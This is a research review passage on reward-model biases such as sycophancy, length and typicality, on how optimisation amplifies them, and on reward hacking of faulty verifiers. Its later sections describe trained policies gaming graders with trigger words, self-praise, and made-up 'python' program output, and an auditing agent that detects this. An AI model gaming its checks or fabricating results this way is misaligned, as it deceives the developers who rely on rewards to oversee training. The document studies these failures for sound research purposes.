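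Language models used as labellers add biases to preference labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs of responses to people and to three model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). People chose the sycophantic response about half the time, while the judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Replacing the human raters with these judges would therefore add a bias towards sycophancy that the raters did not have.

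More specific instructions to labelers might reduce format bias. The UltraFeedback dataset contains labels from GPT-4, which scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the dataset's weaker format biases. Bold text was only slightly more common in preferred responses, which fits their explanation, but the difference for lists was 6.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the 7.2 points in the human votes.

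A reward model can also learn accidental correlations between a property of responses and the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 response pairs from the training data for several Skywork reward models. When only one response was structured as a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time. Good answers may happen to contain more jargon, but a reward model trained on such pairs can learn to reward the jargon itself. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines another possible source of bias, the language model on which developers build a reward model.

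Raters' working conditions may also bias preference labels, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about strained raters remains untested. If strain changes raters' judgements, a reward model learns an average of their preferences in different states, weighted by how common each state is. Raters might still be strained from moderating harmful content, or they might be strained by distressing material in the responses they rank.

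Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and little comes from preference ranking. Preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or earlier exposure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions that could support or refute the idea. Testing some of them requires data that only developers hold.

### When a bias is a real preference

Many people like lists and detailed answers, so a reward model that favours them may be correctly reflecting people's preferences. The dispute is partly about which baseline to measure bias against. Zhang and colleagues treat a 50% win rate as unbiased because the two responses have the same content. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead compare the model's preferences with human judgments of the same pairs, using the majority of three votes on each of 100 pairs per property.

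Whether reward models count as biased toward lists depends on the standard used. Structured responses had a win rate of 89.5%, which is a strong bias by the first standard. But the models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of these pairs, so people shared most of the preference. For jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the pairs.

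The human baseline is better for deciding whether a preference is legitimate, but disagreement on individual pairs is an imperfect measure of bias. If people split evenly between two versions, any reward model will disagree with the majority on about half the pairs by chance. Comparing overall win rates avoids this problem. On average across the five properties, the reward models' win rates differed from people's by 20.5 points, though for sycophancy they were similar.

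Separating a reward model's preference for useful detail from its preference for length requires three versions of an answer: a concise one, one with useful detail, and one padded to the length of the detailed version without adding information. Suppose the reward model scores them 1.0, 1.8 and 1.3. The detailed version scores 0.5 points more than the padded one because of its detail, since their lengths are equal. The padded version scores 0.3 points more than the concise one because of its length or fuller style. If people choose the padded version over the concise one half the time, their preferences don't justify any of that 0.3-point gap. If they choose it 57% of the time, their preference corresponds to a gap of 0.28, which accounts for nearly all of it.

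Existing length tests cover only part of this design. Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers with redundant phrases and asked people to judge them, so their test isolates the effect of padding. Fein and colleagues asked for more explanation and context in their verbose answers, so the penalty they found may apply partly to useful detail.

### Which biases are small

The Skywork labels lean only slightly towards jargon. On the Bradley–Terry scale, 54.4% corresponds to a gap of 0.18, not far above the 0.12 in the earlier length example. The average effect of a language model's style is small too. Option order also has a small effect on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where the four newer reward models varied by 1.8 to 3.3 points.

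The biases against hedging and towards agreement with users often reverse the ranking of right and wrong answers, so they are not small. The reward for invented details is not small either. Skywork-V2-8B is a Bradley–Terry model, so its gap of 2.52 points corresponds to preferring the invented details 93% of the time. The 0.41 points for triple spaces correspond to preferring them 60% of the time.

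A large bias can look small in an audit if it affects few prompts. If one prompt in 20 were about an event that never happened, a gap of 2.52 on those prompts would average 0.13 over the whole set, about the same as the length gap in the earlier example. But on the affected prompts, the gap could outweigh a substantial difference in quality.

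## How optimisation enlarges a small bias

If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 53% of the time, the resulting reward gap of 0.12 can make a policy favour length far more often than the raters did. How much more often depends largely on λ, the strength of the KL penalty.

### What the formula predicts

Shapira and colleagues show why the ideal policy reweights the reference policy's responses by e^(r/λ). Let π* be the ideal policy, and let Z be the average of e^(r/λ) over the reference policy's responses. They rewrite the training objective so that, for any policy π,

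average reward − λ × KL(π, reference) = λ log Z − λ × KL(π, π*)

The term λ log Z is the same for every π. The last term is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so no policy can do better than π*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same solution by calculus.

Z cancels out of the odds, so when answers are otherwise alike, a reward gap of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured property by e^(Δr/λ). The table shows the share of responses with that property when Δr = 0.12.

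| Before training | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.33% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 10% |
| 10% | 11% | 27% | 55% |
| 50% | 53% | 77% | 92% |
| 90% | 91% | 97% | 99% |

A policy that starts out giving the longer answer 50% of the time ends at 53% when λ is 1, the same rate at which the raters chose the longer answer. When λ is 0.1, training raises the raters' odds of 53 to 47 to the tenth power, and the policy gives the longer answer 77% of the time. For a policy that starts at 50%, any λ below 1 therefore exaggerates the raters' bias.

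The KL penalty limits the shift but can't prevent it. Moving from 10% to 27% at λ = 0.1 raises the average reward by 0.020 and the penalty by 0.012. Smaller moves have a higher ratio of reward to penalty, because the gain is proportional to the size of the move while the penalty grows roughly with its square. So however small the gap is, a small enough shift gains more reward than it adds in penalty.

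Only the ratio Δr/λ matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. The percentages in the table apply to rewards that are on the Bradley–Terry scale and are not rescaled before training. Because reward models differ in scale and GRPO rescales their scores, the same λ can produce strong optimisation in one run and weak optimisation in another.

### How far real training follows it

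The formula describes the ideal policy, which real training often can't reach. Suppose the quality scores of both long and short answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At λ = 0.1, the ideal policy's answers are on average ten standard deviations better than the reference policy's. No model will improve that much, so training stops well short of the ideal policy, and length shifts less than the formula predicts. A policy that has improved by two standard deviations has moved about as far as the ideal policy at λ = 0.5, where a gap of 0.12 raises a share of 10% to only 12%.

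This supports the sceptic's point about magnitude only where quality varies a lot. If quality scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an improvement of two standard deviations corresponds to λ = 0.05, and the share rises from 10% to 55%.

Developers also have reasons to keep the penalty weak. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tested GRPO training on mathematics with a KL coefficient of 0.04, which it described as substantially larger than its usual setting. The stronger penalty delayed training collapse, but accuracy was much lower than with the paper's own method because the policy stayed too close to its starting point.

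Without any penalty, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts. Without the penalty, the size of a reward gap affects how fast the policy changes but not where it ends up. In a simple model of training, each step multiplies every response's probability by e^(ηr), where η is a small step size, and rescales. After t steps, a reward gap of Δr has multiplied the odds of the favoured response by e^(ηtΔr), so ηt has the same effect as 1/λ. With η = 0.01, a single step with a gap of 0.12 changes the odds by only about 0.1%, but a thousand steps have the same effect as a penalty of λ = 0.1.

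Replacing the reference policy during training, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, also weakens the penalty. DeepSeek's schedule divides the run into 26 periods. If a preference-trained policy followed the same schedule and reached the ideal in each period, the multiplier would apply 26 times. At λ = 1, one period would raise a share of 10% to 11%, and 26 periods would raise it to about 72%.

Optimisation can also cause mode collapse, in which a model's responses narrow to a few types. A KL penalty offers little practical protection against this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because the ideal policy keeps a nonzero probability for everything the reference policy could write. The probability does stay above zero, but with a gap of 0.12 and λ = 0.001, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the disfavoured response by about 10^−52.

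*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another problem that arises when the model cannot represent the ideal policy. Training then favours whichever policy the model can represent that has the highest objective, which is the average reward minus λ times the KL distance from the reference policy. Suppose a varied policy passes the verifier 98% of the time at a KL distance of 1, and a narrow one passes 99% of the time at a distance of 4. With λ = 0.01, the varied policy has the higher objective, 0.97 against 0.95. With λ = 0.001, the narrow policy has the higher objective, 0.986 against 0.979. As the penalty weakens, even a tiny advantage in average reward outweighs any loss of variety. The paper's prediction is qualitative and does not give the λ at which a real model would collapse.

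### Predicting the shift from the reference policy

Two otherwise identical answers are a special case. For a more general result, let g be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 if it does not. Shapira and colleagues prove that, on any prompt, the ideal policy changes the behaviour's frequency by

change in share = Cov(g, e^(r/λ)) / Z

where the covariance is over responses that the reference policy writes. A developer could therefore estimate the direction of the change before training, by sampling responses from the reference policy and scoring them.

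When optimisation is weak, the result simplifies to

change in share ≈ Cov(g, r) / λ = p(1 − p) × Δr / λ

Here p is the behaviour's share before training, and Δr is the difference in average reward between responses with and without it. With p = 10%, Δr = 0.12 and λ = 1, the formula gives a rise of 1.1 points, which agrees with the table. At λ = 0.1, the approximation gives 10.8 points, but the exact rise is 17.

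The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and close to zero for behaviours that are nearly absent or nearly universal. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy which confidently gives the same answer whatever the user believes will hardly become more sycophantic. But a behaviour that rises from 0.1% to 1.1% gains only one percentage point while becoming eleven times as common, which matters if it is dangerous. With λ = 0.01, the same behaviour would rise from 0.1% to 99% under the formula.

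Because p(1 − p) applies to each prompt separately, a habit's overall frequency doesn't determine how much optimisation will increase it. Suppose a habit appears in 10% of all responses. If it appears in a tenth of the responses to every prompt, a gap of 0.12 at λ = 0.05 raises it to 55%. If it instead appears in every response to a tenth of the prompts and in no others, the ideal policy leaves it at 10%, because no prompt has responses both with and without the habit.

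Average rewards can mislead too when optimisation is strong, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which every response that agrees with the user scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score much higher. If 1% of the corrections score 5, the average correction scores only 0.05. With a reference policy that agrees half the time, agreement rises to 60% at λ = 2, as the averages suggest, but falls to 3% at λ = 0.5, because the rare high-scoring corrections dominate. A reward model that penalises agreement on average can also increase it if a few agreeing responses score very highly. An audit that reports only an average gap would miss both effects.

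### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The reward gap comes from the preference labels, but not simply from how often raters choose agreement. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs in which one response agrees with a mistaken user and the other corrects the mistake. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing response, the relevant quantity is

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs

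If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly, and with unlimited data, B equals the average reward gap.

B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of the agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining 10% win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but B is −0.09 because the few responses that lose heavily outweigh the many that win narrowly. Weak optimisation would therefore reduce agreement.

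Raters' preferences may also not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is then at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average error in the predicted choice probabilities and all those probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. For small biases this guarantee is weak. If the probabilities range from 10% to 90% and the average error is one percentage point, the subtracted term is 0.11, nearly as large as the whole gap of 0.12. In one of their constructed examples with four responses, B is 0.32 but the fitted reward model has a gap of −0.07. Small biases in the labels can therefore shrink or even change sign before optimisation begins.

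Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that agreement bias is stronger when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses. If the prompt contains a mistake, that person may believe it and prefer the answer that repeats it. They did not test this, but a developer could by giving the same pairs of responses to independent raters.

### Choosing the best of N

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N sampling, a policy writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Let U be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. Shapira and colleagues show that selection changes a behaviour's share by

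change in share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This result describes the procedure exactly if there are no ties, but the formula for reinforcement learning describes an ideal that training only approximates.

Best-of-N sampling picks the response with the highest score, so only the ranking of the scores matters. If 10% of a policy's responses have a property that raises the score, and nothing else affects the score, the best of 16 responses has that property 81% of the time, whether it adds 0.12 or 0.001. If differences in quality also affect the score, with a standard deviation of 1, a property that adds 0.12 appears in only about 12% of the selected responses.

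### Experiments on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding pressure from the user to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to be accurate and correct mistakes. Three open reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters scored all the responses.

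Agreeing responses had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Whether training would increase sycophancy overall also depends on the size of each score gap and on how often the policy already agrees.

The measured gaps may partly reflect style. The two instructions could change the tone, length and confidence of the responses as well as their position, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. All three reward models are also older and smaller than the ones developers now use for leading systems.

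The researchers then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction in which sycophancy changes. They split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, and applied best-of-N to responses from a different policy. As N grew, sycophancy rose in the positive-gap group and fell in the negative-gap group, as the theory predicts.

This result follows partly from the design, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. More informatively, the gaps measured on responses written deliberately to agree or correct carried over to responses that another model wrote without instructions to do either. A version of that model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it, but this compares only one pair of models and does not show that the reward gap caused the difference.

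### Several biases at once

If the reward model scores each property independently, a response with several favoured properties receives the sum of their gaps. The sum goes into the exponent, so the effects on the odds multiply. A gap of 0.02 is equivalent to raters choosing the response with the property 50.5% of the time when the responses are otherwise equal. At λ = 0.1, one such gap multiplies the odds by 1.22, and ten that all favour the same response multiply its odds by 7.4. If each of the ten is equally likely to favour or penalise the response, their sum is typically about 0.063 in either direction, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.9.

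The factor of 7.4 compares a response that has all ten properties with one that has none, and such responses may be rare. If each property appears independently in half of the reference policy's responses, fewer than one response in a thousand has all ten. In that case, training raises the frequency of each property from 50% to 55%, so the average response has 5.5 of them instead of 5, a change few users would notice.

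The result is very different if the properties always appear together, for example because a policy has one style that is long, confident, heavily formatted and agreeable, and another that is none of these. The share of the favoured style then rises from 50% to 88%. How much several biases add up therefore depends on how often the properties occur together in the reference policy's outputs, as well as on the reward model. Testing each bias separately would find ten negligible gaps in both cases.

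A property can also spread without being rewarded if it is correlated with one that is. Suppose half of a policy's answers are long, and bold text appears in 80% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones. If the reward model scores long answers 0.12 higher than short ones and bold text has no effect on the score, then at λ = 0.1 the share of long answers rises to 77%, and the share with bold text rises from 50% to 66%. A developer who noticed the extra bold text and looked for a formatting bias in the reward model would not find one.

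### A taste for familiar text

Some biases depend on how likely a response already was. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters prefer familiar, predictable text, partly because people tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They call this typicality bias and measure how typical a response is by the probability that a pretrained model gives it. If that model is also the reference policy, the reward for a response is

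r = true reward + α × log(reference probability)

plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt and so has no effect. Substituting this into the ideal solution gives

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^γ × e^(true reward/λ), where γ = 1 + α/λ

When several responses have the same true reward, training raises their probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. Since γ is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, the most common response becomes even more common. Suppose a model has three equally good answers, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α equals λ, γ is 2 and the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. If α is 0.57 and λ is 0.1, γ is 6.7 and the first answer's probability rises to 99%.

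The value 0.57 is one of two estimates from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues selected 6,874 pairs in which two responses to the same prompt had equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical response was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

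These estimates can't be used directly in the formula because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The two are the same for a one-token answer, but for two answers of 200 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 in the formula. At λ = 0.1, γ would then be 1.03 rather than 6.7.

Typicality can still matter for long answers, because their total log-probabilities differ by much more than those of short ones. The odds are a safer measure of the size of the effect. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 in the Llama analysis and 1.47 in the GLM analysis. The smaller figure corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35, about three times the length gap of 0.12. A reward gap of 0.35 would multiply the odds of the more typical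 response by 33 at λ = 0.1 and by about 2 at λ = 0.5.

Four other preference datasets show the same tendency. In samples of 2,500 pairs from each, the preferred response was the more probable one in 54–62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and on which of five pretrained models computed the probabilities. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so better responses may simply be more probable. GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, so not all of the evidence concerns human taste. Even in HelpSteer, equally correct responses can differ in clarity, so some of the measured preference for typical text may be a preference for clear writing.

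Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether diversity falls during post-training by asking successive versions of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, to write poems. They scored diversity by how much the poems differed in meaning, with a maximum of 100%. The pretrained model scored 45.4%. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered the score to 20.8%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, then lowered it to 10.8%.

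The second drop fits the theory, since DPO and RLHF have the same ideal policy. But typicality bias in preference labels can't explain the larger drop, of almost 25 points, which came before the model had trained on any preference pairs.

Later work also finds more than one cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage at which diversity falls most varies between model families. It also finds that collapse is not inevitable, since some models give more varied answers than the human or other target data they should match. The paper agrees that a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias and that collecting more preference data doesn't remove it.

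When collapse occurs, it can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on prompts where they should choose evenly among several options. Models trained to follow instructions chose the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the favoured option led by more than 14 on the log scale, or odds of over a million to one. The paper attributes the failure to instruction-following post-training but does not single out typicality bias.

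A model can retain the alternatives even when it rarely writes them. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Tulu 3 for several poems together with their probabilities, its diversity score after DPO was about 30%, nearly three times the score for a direct request. Training had changed which poem the model wrote when asked for one, but a different prompt could still recover much of the pretrained model's variety.

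## Errors the model can learn to trigger

The argument's third premise, that the policy can produce what the score favours, easily holds for length. But many verifier errors occur only when a response contains a particular word, layout or kind of mistake, which a policy may produce often, rarely or never. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by adding known errors to an otherwise perfect verifier.

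### Arithmetic with a faulty verifier

The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such answers exactly, so the researchers could track the true reward alongside the faulty one. They used a variant of GRPO to train two models that had not been post-trained, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions, with four answers to each. No question appeared twice, so a policy could benefit only from reward errors that it could exploit across questions.

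The table shows how often the trained models answered new questions correctly on the first attempt.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula markup | 85.2% | 93.0% |
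| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three outcomes. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends near the clean result. In a plateau, it stops improving early. In a collapse, its accuracy falls during training. The term "delay" understates the harm to OLMo when half of its right answers were rejected, since it was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps.

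A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers did far less harm than one with a single trigger word, "python". The "python" verifier also accepted every right answer, so its J could never fall below zero. The analysis of random errors would therefore predict slow learning or none, but not a collapse.

The policies did more than insert the trigger word into their usual answers. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Once all four answers to a question contain it, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training reinforces none of them. With "python", the policies wrote a short program and made up its output. One such answer to the sum above was −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637.

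The model kept much of its underlying ability despite the plateau. With 16 attempts per question, the Qwen model trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training. The model trained on "python" solved 4.0%.

### Which triggers do harm

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

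C(t) = average of A\*(y) over the responses y that contain t

where A\*(y) is the advantage that response y would get from a correct verifier. Suppose one of four answers to a question is right. Its advantage is +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. If the trigger appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage on that question is 0.58. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average, and a negative value means that they are worse.

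The researchers then sampled 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo model and listed three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of them. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
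| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage are typical of competent solutions. They spread along with correct reasoning, and training stalled once they appeared everywhere. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy rewarded for it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as unhelpful as "Reason step by" but half as common, and it disappeared before the false rewards could make it spread.

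Gupta and Joshi summarise this as a loss of accuracy that follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The four examples don't fit that summary. As the product falls from 0.033 to −0.008, the final reward rises from 0.68 to 0.89, but at −0.017 the reward is almost zero. The two factors therefore have to be considered separately. The experiment shows tendencies but doesn't establish thresholds, since each phrase had only one run and even the "rare" phrases appeared in about one answer in 20.

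A toy model by the research group Geodesic shows why a behaviour's initial frequency matters. Each update to a behaviour is proportional to its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its average reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose an honest method earns 0.8 on average, a trick always earns 1, and failure earns 0. If the policy uses the honest method 20% of the time, the trick 1% of the time, and otherwise fails, its average reward is 0.17. The update towards the honest method is 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.126, and the update towards the trick is 0.01 × 0.83 = 0.008, so the honest method becomes dominant first. But the trick earns slightly more, so with enough further training it replaces the honest method. Geodesic stresses that this is an illustration and not proof that language models behave the same way.

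How reliably a trigger works also matters. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, the Qwen policy began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies didn't learn to use the trigger, and training looked almost normal. An answer with made-up program output is nearly always wrong, so at 50% its average reward is about 0.5. Honest arithmetic gets a higher average reward once more than half of its answers are right. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to the trigger's low conditional advantage, but that can't be the reason, because conditional advantage depends on the correct verdicts and not on how often the verifier errs.

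### Triggers too rare to matter

When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already undergone post-training, the model never wrote "python" and trained as if the verifier were perfect. Other triggers were hard to hit. A verifier that accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths mostly caused only a delay, unless the range was wide or lay near 300 tokens, the length answers converged to anyway.

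The more answers a policy generates during training, the more likely it is to produce a rare trigger. A run at these settings contains 128,000 answers, so a trigger that occurs once in a million answers has about a 12% chance of appearing at least once. In a run the size of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, with 5.3 million answers, it would appear about five times.

The harm from a verifier error also depends on the starting model. The tolerance for nearly correct answers made the two main models plateau, but it made Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapse at every threshold tested except the smallest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them taught it nothing useful.

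### One-sided tolerances and rejected answers

A verifier that makes fewer errors can also harm training more. Egashira and colleagues kept only half of the tolerance around the right answer, so the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high but not slightly too low, or the reverse. This verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

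The likely reason is that the one-sided tolerance rewards consistent overestimates. Suppose a policy's answers scatter around a central value. If the verifier accepts anything within 10% of the truth on either side, the policy passes most often when that central value is the truth. If the verifier accepts only answers from the truth up to 10% above it, the policy passes most often when the central value is about 5% too high. With both tolerances, the false-positive rate rose close to 1 during training, but only the one-sided tolerance pulled the policy away from the right answer.

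Systematic false negatives do much less harm, because the policy earns more reward by avoiding them. If a verifier rejects correct answers in one format, the policy switches to another, and the verifier is then accurate on nearly everything the policy writes. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Its false-negative rate started near 1 but fell quickly as Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, although the workarounds conspicuously changed their behaviour.

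However, the policy can't always avoid a verifier's errors. If a verifier rejects every answer to questions in one subject, it gives the policy no signal for learning that subject.

Errors of different kinds can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the "Certainly" trigger, and let the rejection take priority when both applied. Qwen answered in Chinese, so it had no incentive to write "Certainly", and the errors only delayed its learning. OLMo collapsed completely, although neither error alone had made it collapse.

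### Mixing in a correct verifier

Developers sometimes have an accurate check that is impractical to use on every step. Egashira and colleagues simulated this by alternating between the faulty verifier and a correct one. For the errors that cause a plateau, using the correct verifier on one step in ten recovered most of the lost accuracy. For "python", using it on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, while using it on one step in two prevented it.

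In most of these runs, the policy still learned to write the trigger in nearly every answer, but it combined the trigger with correct reasoning. Because the faulty verifier then accepted everything, it gave no training signal, and further learning came from the steps with the correct verifier. Accuracy recovered, but a user of such a model would still see "Certainly" at the start of nearly every answer.

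### Eight biases planted in a judge

Many tasks that judges grade have no clear right answer, unlike arithmetic. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge that scores responses against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. One judge gave the normal score, and a second added 0.5 if the response had a chosen property: specific words, a tone of blessing, self-praise, or a fixed structure. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions.

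A bonus of 0.5 is not a small bias, because the researchers counted any normal score above 0.5 as success. The experiment is more useful for showing which biases a policy finds and when. The researchers judged when exploitation began from the gap between the biased and normal scores and from the share of high-scoring responses with the property. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, dividing the odds of the property among successful responses by its odds among unsuccessful ones.

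| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Structure | not reported | never |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | not reported | never |

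Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner the more strongly its property correlated with success. This agrees with the results on conditional advantage, because that measure also describes how a trigger relates to good answers. But with only three exploited biases per dataset, the order would match in both by chance one time in 36. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the remaining two properties were too rare in their datasets for the policy to discover.

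The biases that the model discovered late harmed its performance the most. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. Self-praise also caused the largest drop on the instruction-following test. The phrase experiments, which found that rare, unhelpful triggers disappear, lasted at most 300 steps. The model discovered both self-praise biases only after step 300, so that finding may not hold in longer training.

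Once the policy had found a bias, exploitation usually spread fast. The exception was structure, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Structure was also the hardest property for Qwen3-4B to produce on request, with a success rate of 66% compared with at least 95% for the others. A policy's lack of skill can therefore limit exploitation even when the bonus is large.

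The researchers also built an auditing agent, a language model with analysis tools that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. It sees the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is, and narrows down when exploitation began. The best version flagged all six exploited biases, and its estimated start dates were off from the reference dates by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that read three responses at each of 16 fixed steps missed three of the six. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test did not measure false alarms.

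Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no monitor can detect wrongly accepted responses from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if those responses were right. The agent's success doesn't contradict the proof, because a language model can recognise irrelevant self-praise using knowledge from its earlier training, which is not part of the record. Their remedy, projected audit correction, also depends on information from outside the record, in this case labels of correctness.

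### Unit tests that let wrong programs through

Real verifiers have errors that nobody planted, and a policy might not exploit them even when they are common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 tests per problem. The study trained pairs of small models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families on the same 250 problems, rewarding one model in each pair with the original tests and the other with the extra tests. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance.

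In the first quarter of the Qwen model's training, 14.5% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. In the last quarter, 15.2% did, a difference within the margin of error. On problems outside the training set, the model trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points worse, and a gap above 0.75 points is unlikely. But its training reward was 8.37 points higher, so a developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated its ability.

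Runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models also showed no growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly reliable, but the Llama runs would probably not have detected a four-point rise. About half of the apparent errors in the Qwen runs were not real, because the extra tests sometimes reject acceptable programs.

Unlike "python", these errors involve no single trick that works across problems. Each wrong program happens to pass the few tests for its own problem. On the problem with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. The original tests also usually accept correct programs, whereas the wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's experiments rejected them.

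Moya and colleagues give a condition that helps explain the flat share. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong, and assume that the verifier never rejects a right response. With small enough steps, q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions of parameter change that most increase the log-probability of right, wrongly accepted and rejected responses, respectively. The first term is positive if parameter changes that favour right responses over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted responses over right ones. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so wrongly accepted responses can make further ones more likely.

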